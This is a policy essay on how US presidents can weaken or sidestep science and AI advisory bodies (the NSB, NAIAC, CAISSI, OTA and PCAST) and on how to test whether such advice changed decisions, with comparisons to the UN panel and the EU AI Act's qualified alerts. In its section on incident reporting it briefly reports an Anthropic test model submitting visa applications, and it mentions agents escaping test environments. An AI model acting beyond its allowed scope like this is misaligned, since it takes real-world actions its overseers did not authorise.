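The National Science Board had almost every protection that PSAC lacked. Congress created it in 1950 to oversee the NSF and to advise the president and Congress. Its members serve six-year terms, staggered so that no president replaces them all at once, and the law requires them to be eminent in their fields. Despite these protections, all 22 sitting members received an email on 24 April 2026 ending their appointments immediately.

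The email gave no reason. As Scientific American's *Entire NSF science advisory board fired by Trump administration* points out, only Congress can dissolve the board itself, and the administration did not try to do so. *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that the White House later said the board's powers might need updating. One dismissed member suspected the administration wanted to make room for advisers to a new NSF director. Another thought it wanted to stop the board from lobbying Congress against budget cuts.

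The board had not fought the president in public as the ABM critics had. Some scientists criticised it for staying too quiet while the administration cut the NSF, and one dismissed member, the engineer Marvi Matos Rodriguez, agreed with them. Its chairman, Victor McCrary, replied that the board had lobbied Congress and industry on the NSF's behalf. The members lost their seats despite their discretion, which weakens the lesson cautious advisers might draw from PSAC that keeping disagreements private will protect their positions.

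Staggered terms limit how many members a president can replace as terms expire, but they failed here because they don't stop him from dismissing everyone. In 2021 President Biden removed Roger Severino from the council of the Administrative Conference, which recommends improvements to agencies' procedures, before Severino's three-year term ended. Severino sued, and in 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington held that a fixed term does not by itself limit the president's power to remove someone. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who had a four-year term, hours after the bureau published weak employment figures.

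Whole boards had lost their members before. When George W. Bush took office in 2001, his administration dismissed the entire committee that advised the State Department on the technical side of arms control, according to its chairman, Richard Garwin (Union of Concerned Scientists' *Arms Control Panel Dismissed* (2001)). In January 2025 the Homeland Security order also removed every member of the Aviation Security Advisory Committee. Congress requires that committee by law, and it continued to exist without members.

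NAIAC, which exists in law but shows no sign of working, may be in the same condition. NIST's page on the committee, last updated on 22 July 2026, invites nominations all year round and says that members may be asked about subjects from Trump's 2025 AI plan, which suggests that officials intend to use the committee. But the first members' three-year terms ran out in spring 2025 unless the secretary of commerce renewed them. There is no public list of members and no meetings are scheduled, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone has replaced them.

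A president can weaken a body that depends on its director by removing that one person. The White House asked Collin Burns to resign from CAISSI in April 2026 after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Hindustan Times reported that some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with the company. Burns had been there only four days, so he is very unlikely to have lost the job over anything CAISSI had found. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July, and the administration gave no explanation, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Legal protection against removal would not stop a director from choosing to leave.

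Congress could pass a law that lets the president remove an adviser only for neglect of duty or misconduct. Having worked for a disfavoured company would not count, although a real conflict of interest might. Whether the courts would uphold this protection is uncertain. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar rule for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, because one person held so much executive power. People who only give advice hold no executive power, and the court has in the past let Congress protect subordinate officials with narrow duties. CAISSI's director, who tests models and writes reports, is closer to such an official than to the head of an enforcement agency.

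The more power an AI body has over companies, the weaker the legal case for protecting its leaders from the president, so people drafting AI laws face a difficult choice between the two. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several proposals that would give the government strong powers, including an independent AI safety agency and emergency orders to suspend a model's development. It may be safer for a protected body to evaluate models and for a separate body, under the president's control, to decide what to do about them.

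A weaker rule would require the president to give Congress notice and reasons. Such a rule covered inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, but Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without the required 30 days' notice. That September a federal judge found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them. A deadline for filling empty seats would probably help more. The National Academies could fill any NAIAC seats that the secretary of commerce had not filled within, say, 90 days, though this too would invite a lawsuit.

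### Cutting off money and information

Congress can best protect advisers from a president through their funding, because it controls appropriations. Trump twice proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half, and Congress refused the first time. But Congress has also cut advisers' funding itself, substantially reducing OSTP's budget in fiscal year 2012. The administration then moved the cost of PCAST to the Energy Department.

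Putting CAISSI into law would not necessarily give it any money. Obernolte's bill authorises $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the funds. He offered amendments to raise the figure to the $100 million he preferred and to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Brian Babin, the committee's chairman, also worried that a larger figure might delay the bill. In Roll Call's account, the debate was about money and staff, not the director's job security.

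A president can sometimes withhold even money that Congress has appropriated. In August 2025 the administration withheld about $4 billion in foreign aid until it had nearly expired, and the Supreme Court allowed this the next month while the case continued. An advisory body's budget is so small that few members of Congress would notice a similar delay.

Officials can also weaken an advisory body by withholding information from it. The National Science Board had a legal duty to approve the NSF's budget, but several members said that the White House budget office had told the foundation's leaders not to share details of its spending with them. Without those details, the board could still approve the budget but could not judge it sensibly. A statute for an AI committee should give it a right to specific documents, such as CAISI's evaluations, and name an official who must supply them by a deadline.

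### Stopping the reports

In June 2026, officials told CAISSI to pause its publications but left its budget and legal status unchanged. The dismissal of the National Science Board may also have held up a publication. The Board was due to meet on 5 May, and members said it was about to release a report on how the United States was losing scientific ground to China.

Congress can respond by requiring reports, but they have to be frequent enough to keep up with AI, and the deadlines have to be enforced. NAIAC's statute requires a report at least every three years, and several generations of AI models appear in that time. The first report was due in January 2022, three months before NAIAC had any members, even though President Biden had no quarrel with it. A missed deadline usually has no consequence unless a congressional committee complains.

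The law on the National Taxpayer Advocate, who investigates complaints about the US tax agency, offers a better model. It requires the advocate to send two reports a year directly to the tax committees of Congress, without prior review by the tax agency, the Treasury or the White House budget office. Congress could give CAISSI's director the same duty, with a classified version where necessary. The president could still block a report by dismissing the director before it was due, but the missed deadline would be a warning.

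Legal protection for an advisory body does not oblige anyone to consult it. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and included the Commerce Department but not CAISSI. A national-security memorandum from June 2026 also left CAISSI out of its section on AI threats. Because an administration can bypass an advisory body this easily, it has less reason to abolish one.

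### Advisers whom no president can dismiss

Before PSAC ended, Congress created an advisory body that worked for Congress rather than for the president, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Nixon signed the law establishing it in October 1972. Six senators and six representatives governed OTA, split equally between the parties, so neither party could direct its studies alone. It produced about 750 reports over 23 years.

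OTA could contradict a president without fear of dismissal, and it did so on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. In 1984 it published a paper in which the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defence, judged a near-perfect missile defence too unlikely to base policy on. But OTA still depended on the executive branch when its work involved classified information. When it finished a longer study of the programme in 1988, the Pentagon did not clear the last three chapters, and OTA published the report without them.

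Republicans won both houses of Congress in 1994, and the new majority stopped funding OTA, which closed at the end of September 1995. The rival explanations for its closure closely resemble those for PSAC's. Some Republicans still resented its work on missile defence. Others said that its reports often took more than a year, too long to help with legislation. The new leaders had also promised to cut Congress's own spending and wanted to start with a visible cut. OTA was outside the president's control, but it depended on a majority in Congress, which could close it by removing one line from a budget.

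Congress has since rebuilt part of OTA inside its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. The president chooses the head of GAO, with the Senate's consent, from candidates whom congressional leaders recommend, but the head serves for 15 years and only Congress can remove him. Another model is the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, whose 12 members are all chosen by both parties' leaders in Congress. A similar commission on AI could hire cleared staff and hold hearings, and it would survive a change of president better than NAIAC has.

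Working for Congress does not guarantee protection from the president, however. In May 2025 Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress and then Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, which is part of the library. The day before Perlmutter's dismissal, the office had released a report finding that some training of AI models on copyrighted work went beyond what the law allows. Perlmutter sued, and the government argued that the library exercises executive power despite its name.

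No one president controls an international panel. The International AI Safety Report began after the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads more than 100 experts who summarise research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, with advice from a panel nominated by about 30 countries. They published a full report in January 2025 and another in February 2026, the second without the endorsement of the United States. Britain provides the secretariat through UK AISI, so a hostile British government could do more damage to the report than a hostile American one.

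The United Nations panel is more formal. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality. The assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel may not cover military uses of AI, and its annual summary must not prescribe policies.

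Both panels can reliably tell the public what researchers know. But they work mostly from published research and can't demand to see an unreleased model, so an American president who wanted to know whether next month's model could attack the power grid would get little help from them. They would be most useful if the president had silenced his own experts, because journalists and Congress would still have an authoritative source to check his claims against.

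### What the Congress of 2027 could enact

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump responded on election night with a picture of a red cap reading "VETO" (AP, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*). The next morning he told reporters that he would probably get along with the Democrats unless they were destructive (Reuters, *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*).

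Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. That much Republican support looks unattainable for an AI agency with strong powers. It is more plausible for CAISSI's statute, since every Republican and Democrat who voted on it in the Science Committee supported it.

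The statute may still get caught up in the dispute over state AI laws. Obernolte has also drafted a wider bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan that would both establish CAISSI in law and limit state AI laws. In late November he hoped to pass AI legislation before the new Congress met on 3 January, with $100 million a year for CAISSI from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian business daily Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Trahan was rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, and might proceed without him. A short bill that only established CAISSI in law, gave it a budget and required it to report to Congress would avoid that dispute.

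Congress could also attach these provisions to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill or the bills that keep the government open. In *The Congress that could decide AI*, a podcast commentary that favours much stricter regulation, Wiblin suggests funding CAISSI this way. The method suits funding better than protection from dismissal, because a president may accept an extra $100 million to get a defence budget, but presidents of both parties have objected to limits on whom they can dismiss.

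Congress can take some steps without the president's signature. Either house can set up a select committee on AI by its own vote and hire scientists for it. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled one out in October, though some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their committees' jurisdiction. Existing committees can subpoena CAISSI's unpublished evaluations and call Burns and Fall to testify about why they left. The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees who won't promise to let the centre report.

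Congress could restart the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) without passing a new law, because it cut off the office's money in 1995 but never repealed the statute that created it. The House voted $6 million for this in 2019, but the Senate did not agree. The money would go into the bill that funds Congress itself, which a president can veto but seldom has much reason to. OTA cost about $22 million in its last full year, or somewhat more than twice that in 2026 prices. Recruiting new staff would take perhaps a year, so an office funded in 2027 could produce its first reports on AI before Trump's term ends in January 2029.

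## Whether the advice changed decisions

The Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports, but that total doesn't show how often a report changed a vote. The effect of PSAC, and of the bodies that now advise governments on AI, is just as hard to judge. If a president's decision matches the advice, the advice may have caused the decision, or the president may have intended it all along.

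### A test of influence

Advice mattered if the decision would have been different without it. That can't be observed directly, but a historian can compare what a president intended before he heard his advisers with what he did afterwards. If he moved towards their position and there is no other obvious cause, that is good evidence that they influenced him.

Counting accepted recommendations is easier than finding out whether advice changed decisions, but it can mislead. Suppose a committee makes ten recommendations, seven of which the government already plans to carry out. If the government carries out those seven and one more, it has accepted 80 per cent of the committee's advice, but the advice has changed at most one decision. The committee could raise its acceptance rate by recommending only what officials already want.

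A count of changed decisions can also miss influence. An air force that expects PSAC to find the flaw in a weapon may never propose the weapon, which leaves no decision to examine. PSAC may have had much influence of this kind, but nobody can measure it.

### What a study of PCAST found

Scholars distinguish instrumental advice, which informs or changes a decision, from symbolic advice, which lends authority to a decision already made or shows the public that a government takes a subject seriously. *Public advocates, private advisors* (Evans and Matthews 2024) applies this distinction to PCAST from 1990 to 2023.

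They drew on official documents, archives and interviews with 19 former members. For each president's council, they examined its independence, working conditions, the kind of advice it gave and the publicity around it. They took independence, private debate and substantial recommendations as signs of an instrumental role, and visible dependence on the White House and a carefully promoted public image as signs of a symbolic one.

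They found that PCAST played both roles under every president, though its independence and activity varied a lot. Obama met his council often, and it produced 36 reports and letters with 440 recommendations in eight years. Trump never met his first-term council, which produced three reports. Before 2012 PCAST's budget averaged about $600,000 a year, compared with more than $10 million for PSAC after adjusting for inflation. One member of Clinton's council, David Shaw, paid for a report on educational technology himself.

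These criteria measure whether a council was in a position to influence decisions, not whether it did. Evans and Matthews count well-developed recommendations as a strong sign of an instrumental role even if nobody acts on them. Former members also have some reason to remember their work as useful. Evans and Matthews call for more research on when recommendations became budgets, orders or laws.

It does credit PCAST with a few specific changes. In 2015 the council recommended making it easier to buy hearing aids without a prescription, and the Food and Drug Administration allowed this in 2022. This is a fairly good case, because hearing aids were well outside PCAST's usual subjects. But the National Academies made a similar recommendation in 2016, and in 2017 Congress passed a law requiring the change, so PCAST deserves only part of the credit.

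The other two cases are harder to interpret. Evans and Matthews write that a 2009 report on the H1N1 flu pandemic led to a new White House office for global health security in 2015, but the 2014 Ebola epidemic seems at least as likely a cause. In a 2016 report, PCAST questioned the scientific basis of several forensic methods, including bite-mark comparison. Obama's attorney general, Loretta Lynch, declined to adopt its recommendations on courtroom evidence, but defence lawyers and judges have cited the report ever since.

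George W. Bush's two PCAST co-chairs said they had made their reports useful by staying close to the administration and choosing subjects that already interested it. That was sensible, since a report on a subject nobody is working on usually goes unread. Their approach also makes the reports' influence harder to detect, because the administration might have acted on those subjects anyway.

### A ledger of PSAC's advice

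The table applies the test to eight PSAC cases. The last column is a judgement, and a historian who gave more weight to the advisers' memoirs would probably credit the advice with more influence.

| Case | What the president wanted beforehand | Advice from PSAC or its chairman | Decision | Did the advice change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the space programme, 1958 | Leaned towards the Pentagon | Create a civilian agency | NASA | Probably |
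| *Introduction to Outer Space*, 1958 | To calm the public | An explanation of what satellites could do | Published | No; its use was symbolic |
| B-70 bomber, 1959 | To cut it | Sceptical of the bomber | Cut to a prototype | Little; it supplied technical reasons |
| Crewed Moon landing, 1961 | A way to beat the Soviet Union | Against | Apollo | No |
| Route to the Moon, 1962 | No strong view | Against NASA's choice | NASA's choice | No |
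| Pesticides, 1963 | To answer public alarm | Phase out long-lasting poisons | Some tighter rules | In part |
| Missile defence, 1967 | To avoid a political fight | Mostly against any system | A light system | Perhaps its size |
| Supersonic transport, 1969 | To keep the US lead in aviation | Cancel it | Approved; Congress ended it in 1971 | Not Nixon's decision |

The creation of NASA is the best example of a president taking PSAC's advice. In early February 1958 Eisenhower told Republican leaders in Congress that he was inclined to leave space with the Defense Department, which already had the rockets. Killian and PSAC argued that much of the work would be scientific and that military control would hamper it. With the Budget Bureau, they proposed building a civilian agency around an existing aeronautics research committee. Eisenhower changed his mind and approved the plan on 5 March, though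 Vice President Nixon was also pressing him for a civilian agency.

The pesticide report had a smaller effect. When Kennedy released it, he said he had told the agencies to carry out its recommendations. In 1964, as the panel had wanted, Congress closed a loophole that had let manufacturers keep selling a pesticide after the government refused to register it. The panel also wanted the country to eventually stop using long-lasting poisons such as DDT, but the federal government didn't ban most uses of DDT until 1972, after years of lawsuits and the creation of the Environmental Protection Agency.

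PSAC's advice had little effect on Kennedy's decision to send people to the Moon. In December 1960, a panel led by Hornig estimated that a landing would cost $26 billion to $38 billion on top of the cost of flying people around the Moon. Eisenhower found such figures absurd, but Kennedy accepted costs of a similar order. Apollo ended up costing less in total than the panel's lower figure.

PSAC also lost the argument over how to reach the Moon. In 1962 NASA chose to send a small craft down to the surface while the main ship waited in lunar orbit. Wiesner and a PSAC panel thought other methods were better, and that September Wiesner argued with NASA's engineers in front of Kennedy at the rocket centre in Alabama. NASA kept its plan, which worked. PSAC's advice may have been reasonable given the evidence in 1962, but presidents were not always wrong to overrule it.

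The advice given at the missile-defence meeting of 4 January 1967 seems to have been only partly overruled. That September, McNamara chose a light system, which he priced at about $5 billion, and rejected a heavy one that might have cost $40 billion.

Morton Halperin, who worked in the Pentagon when the decision was made, described it as a compromise in a 1972 article. The Joint Chiefs and powerful senators wanted a defence, an election was coming, and McNamara opposed the heavy system. On that account, the scientists' advice probably helped McNamara limit the deployment to a light system, and he then named them in his speech to make his decision look authoritative. The advice could therefore have been instrumental in January but symbolic by September.

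We can't estimate PSAC's success rate from these cases. Historians know them well because they were large or controversial, and PSAC's routine work on budgets and panels may have succeeded more often or less. The cases do show how much the advisers' influence depended on whether the president already had a firm view. Eisenhower had no settled plan for a space agency, so Killian could persuade him, whereas Wiesner could not persuade Kennedy, who already knew what he wanted from the Moon landing.

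### Whether there was a golden age

Many scientists remember the years from 1957 to about 1963 as a golden age of science advice. Killian's memoir encouraged this view, and so did a 1980 collection of essays from William Golden, who had advised Truman on the original committee. Several contributors wanted a president to bring PSAC back. Zuoyue Wang's history supports the golden-age view better than memoirs can, because he worked from archives.

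Roger Pielke and Roberta Klein were more sceptical in a 2009 article on the rise and fall of the science adviser. They argued that the days after Sputnik had made scientists seem central to presidential power, but that since then the adviser had mostly coordinated budgets and programmes. On this view, the early years were an exception, and later advisers look like failures only because people compare them with Killian.

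PSAC's early record is also less impressive than the memoirs suggest. Eisenhower put the 1960 nuclear war plan into effect despite Kistiakowsky's criticisms, and he left office without a test-ban treaty. PSAC's experts also advised against rushing a nuclear-powered bomber into flight, and Eisenhower agreed with them. Yet supporters in Congress and the Air Force kept the project alive for more than two years, until Kennedy cancelled it in March 1961. By then the government had spent about $1 billion on it.

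The two sides are partly measuring different things. Scientists had exceptional access to Eisenhower, and he took their work seriously, but the period was less of a golden age for their influence on his decisions. Eisenhower himself wanted to restrain military spending, so it is easy to give Killian and Kistiakowsky too much credit for his restraint. I think the period is remembered somewhat too kindly, although the decision on NASA shows that the advisers could change Eisenhower's mind on a large question.

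### Reagan's missile-defence speech

People who want PSAC back often cite Reagan's speech of 23 March 1983, in which he called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". They argue that if PSAC had still existed, somebody would have told him the technology was not ready.

Reagan did have a committee of outside scientists, the White House Science Council, but it reported to Keyworth, who had set it up in 1982, and not to the president. One of its panels, led by the physicist Edward Frieman, spent about a year studying new military technologies, including lasers, and found nothing that justified a large new commitment to missile defence. Nobody had asked the panel to judge the proposal in the speech, because the proposal did not yet exist.

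The idea reached the speech by another route. On 11 February 1983 the Joint Chiefs recommended that Reagan put more emphasis on defence, without a detailed technical study to support the recommendation. A few people on the National Security Council staff then drafted the announcement in secret. Keyworth consulted several members of his council a few days before the speech. Some had strong doubts, but by then they could do little more than suggest changes to the wording. A team under the former NASA administrator James Fletcher carried out the main technical study that summer and autumn. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that it would take at least another ten years of research to learn whether lasers and particle beams could work as missile defences.

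Reagan committed himself to a goal in public before asking for the main feasibility study, which was plainly the wrong order. Even so, PSAC might not have stopped him. He disliked relying on the threat of retaliation and had wanted a missile defence for years, much as Kennedy had wanted a victory in space. His staff kept the draft speech from most of the Pentagon and could have kept it from PSAC as well. Keyworth, whose job was to bring technical doubts to the president, decided to support the speech.

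Reagan also ordered research, not deployment, and PSAC seldom objected to research, so the committee might have endorsed much of what he ordered. It would probably have objected to his promise about what the research would achieve. A PSAC with Killian's access might have persuaded Reagan to describe the goal more modestly, and perhaps to spend less than the roughly $30 billion the programme had cost by 1993. That is a reasonable guess, but we can't confirm it from one case in which there was no committee.

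### What became of NAIAC's recommendations

NAIAC's record includes one clear example of symbolic advice. In November 2023, the committee issued a statement supporting President Biden's main executive order on AI, which he had already signed. The statement may have helped Biden politically, but it came too late to affect the order.

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) also made its December 2023 recommendation on the US AI Safety Institute after the main decision, since the government had announced the institute on 1 November. *National AI Advisory Committee* lists an October recommendation on creating institutions to support safer AI, which came before the announcement. But a few weeks is too little time for a government to found an institute in response to a proposal, and Britain was setting up its own at the same time. NAIAC could still have influenced how the American institute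 worked, but it did not secure generous funding for the institute.

The National Science Foundation launched a pilot version of a national computing resource for researchers in January 2024, but this is weak evidence of NAIAC's influence. NAIAC supported the resource when the project already had a plan and influential backers. The law that called for NAIAC had also called for a separate task force to plan the resource, and the task force published its plan in January 2023, several months before NAIAC's first annual report.

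Its November 2023 proposal for reporting harmful AI incidents is the most interesting case, because the government had not already decided to do it. For almost three years, the federal government built no general reporting system. California acted first, and since January 2026 its law has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Then in October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force told Emil Michael to set up federal reporting.

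Although NAIAC's proposal came first, the incidents of 2026 explain the decision much better. The same week, the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification. Stan reports that the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The incidents would have given even an official who had never heard of NAIAC enough reason to want a reporting system.

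Old advice can still be useful in such a moment because it saves officials from starting from nothing. It is not yet clear whether the Force has used NAIAC's work this way, but if its final standards closely followed the 2023 proposal, that would be some evidence that the proposal mattered. According to CNA, Michael described progress on national standards for incident reports at a meeting on 12 November, where the Force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* notes that the administration had not announced any mandatory reporting by then.

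In January 2025, shortly before Trump took office, NAIAC prepared a draft report with recommendations for his administration. Nearly all the original members' terms ended that April, which left them about three months to press for it. In February the White House asked the public for ideas for a new AI plan. The plan, released in July, supported training for workers and the computing resource, both of which NAIAC had recommended earlier. Universities and technology companies had also asked for these, so the plan is poor evidence that anybody used the draft.

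None of the four proposals clearly passes the test. This doesn't show that NAIAC was useless, since it was young, met part-time and lost its audience when the presidency changed hands. The incident-reporting proposal looks better now than it did in 2023, but its foresight isn't evidence of influence, because the government acted only after the harm that a reporting system was supposed to help prevent.

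### The PCAST report on AI risks

The risk report that the Super Intelligence Force requested from PCAST in October 2026 is a chance to apply the test in advance. According to Gold, the first of the report's three subjects is cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The second is biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses. The third is "model control and accountability", which presumably includes AI agents that escape from their test environments.

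The 120-day limit applies to the Force's own report, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. No separate deadline for PCAST is public. PCAST's findings would have to reach the Force some weeks before 12 February 2027 to be of much use, which leaves about three months from the date of the request. That is tight but possible. The H1N1 report came out in August 2009, about four months after the virus first caused alarm.

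PCAST has not yet published any findings. In early November the White House was still saying only that Trump had commissioned the report, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The known results of the Force's later meetings concern incident reporting and the companies' voluntary accord.

The administration's position before the report is unusually clear. Trump opposes new regulation and prefers voluntary audits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a member of the Force, has called warnings about existential risk alarmist and wants the industry to police itself. If PCAST recommends compulsory incident reports and the Force then adopts them, the report will probably have changed the decision, unless another serious incident happens first. If PCAST endorses voluntary controls, the Force will gain a respectable scientific argument for its existing policy.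 PCAST could honestly reach that conclusion, but outsiders couldn't tell from it whether the advice had any influence. PCAST is more likely to endorse voluntary controls because technology executives dominate its membership.

The Force is also making decisions on the report's subjects without waiting for it. On 3 December the companies in the accord committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, CNA reports. They also agreed to announce by the end of December how they would monitor whether their models access computer systems in unexpected ways. Both commitments concern model control. PCAST could still improve the standards, but companies that have just hired auditors and set up procedures will be reluctant to change them.

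At the same meeting, officials repeated a government assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no immediate and widespread threat to cryptography, the mathematics that protects data online. The government evidently reached this technical judgement on PCAST's first subject without PCAST's report. A change in one of these early positions would be the best evidence that the report had influence.

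### The EU panel's qualified alerts

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to help the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, and gave the panel a formal way to demand attention. The Commission has appointed 60 members for two-year terms, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Members must be independent of AI providers, so the panel could not include someone in Zuckerberg's position.

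Article 90 of the act lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for "systemic risk", a category with extra duties for the provider. The act presumes that a model belongs in this category if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also add models on other grounds.

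Only the panel can issue such an alert. A developer's employee who discovers a danger would have to take the evidence to the panel or complain by another route. The alert must identify a contact at the provider, set out the facts and give the panel's reasons. The panel can include information it gathered on its own initiative. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider, if the panel needs the information for its work and can justify the request.

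After an alert, the Commission may use its powers of inspection, and it can eventually require the provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It must first inform the European AI Board, where the member states are represented, and then report any measures it takes to the Board. But the article says the Commission "may" act, so an alert can't force it to investigate, and the act itself sets no deadline for a decision.

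An alert therefore gives the panel less power than its name suggests. Its main advantage is that experts can start the process themselves. Garwin's panel on the supersonic transport had to wait for Nixon to ask for its opinion and then for the White House to release it. The EU panel could read UK AISI's published results on GPT-6 Astra, decide that they pointed to a concrete risk in Europe, and send an alert without anyone's permission. The Commission would then have a dated document with reasons, and the Board could ask what the Commission had done about it.

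That would also make influence easier to judge. If the AI Office had shown no interest in a model before an alert and opened an investigation two weeks after it, the alert would be the likely explanation. Outsiders might not learn enough to tell, though, because alerts can contain trade secrets. There is no public sign of an alert so far, and the panel is still new. Its second regular meeting, on 23 November 2026, was the first that members could attend in person, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

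American law has a weaker rule. Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, when a committee that advises the president submits a public report, the president or his delegate has one year to tell Congress how he proposes to act on the recommendations, or why he won't. The law sets no penalty for failing to respond. The deadline is also much too long for AI. If PCAST submits its risk report in January 2027, the president need not respond until January 2028, when the models described in the report will probably be several generations old.
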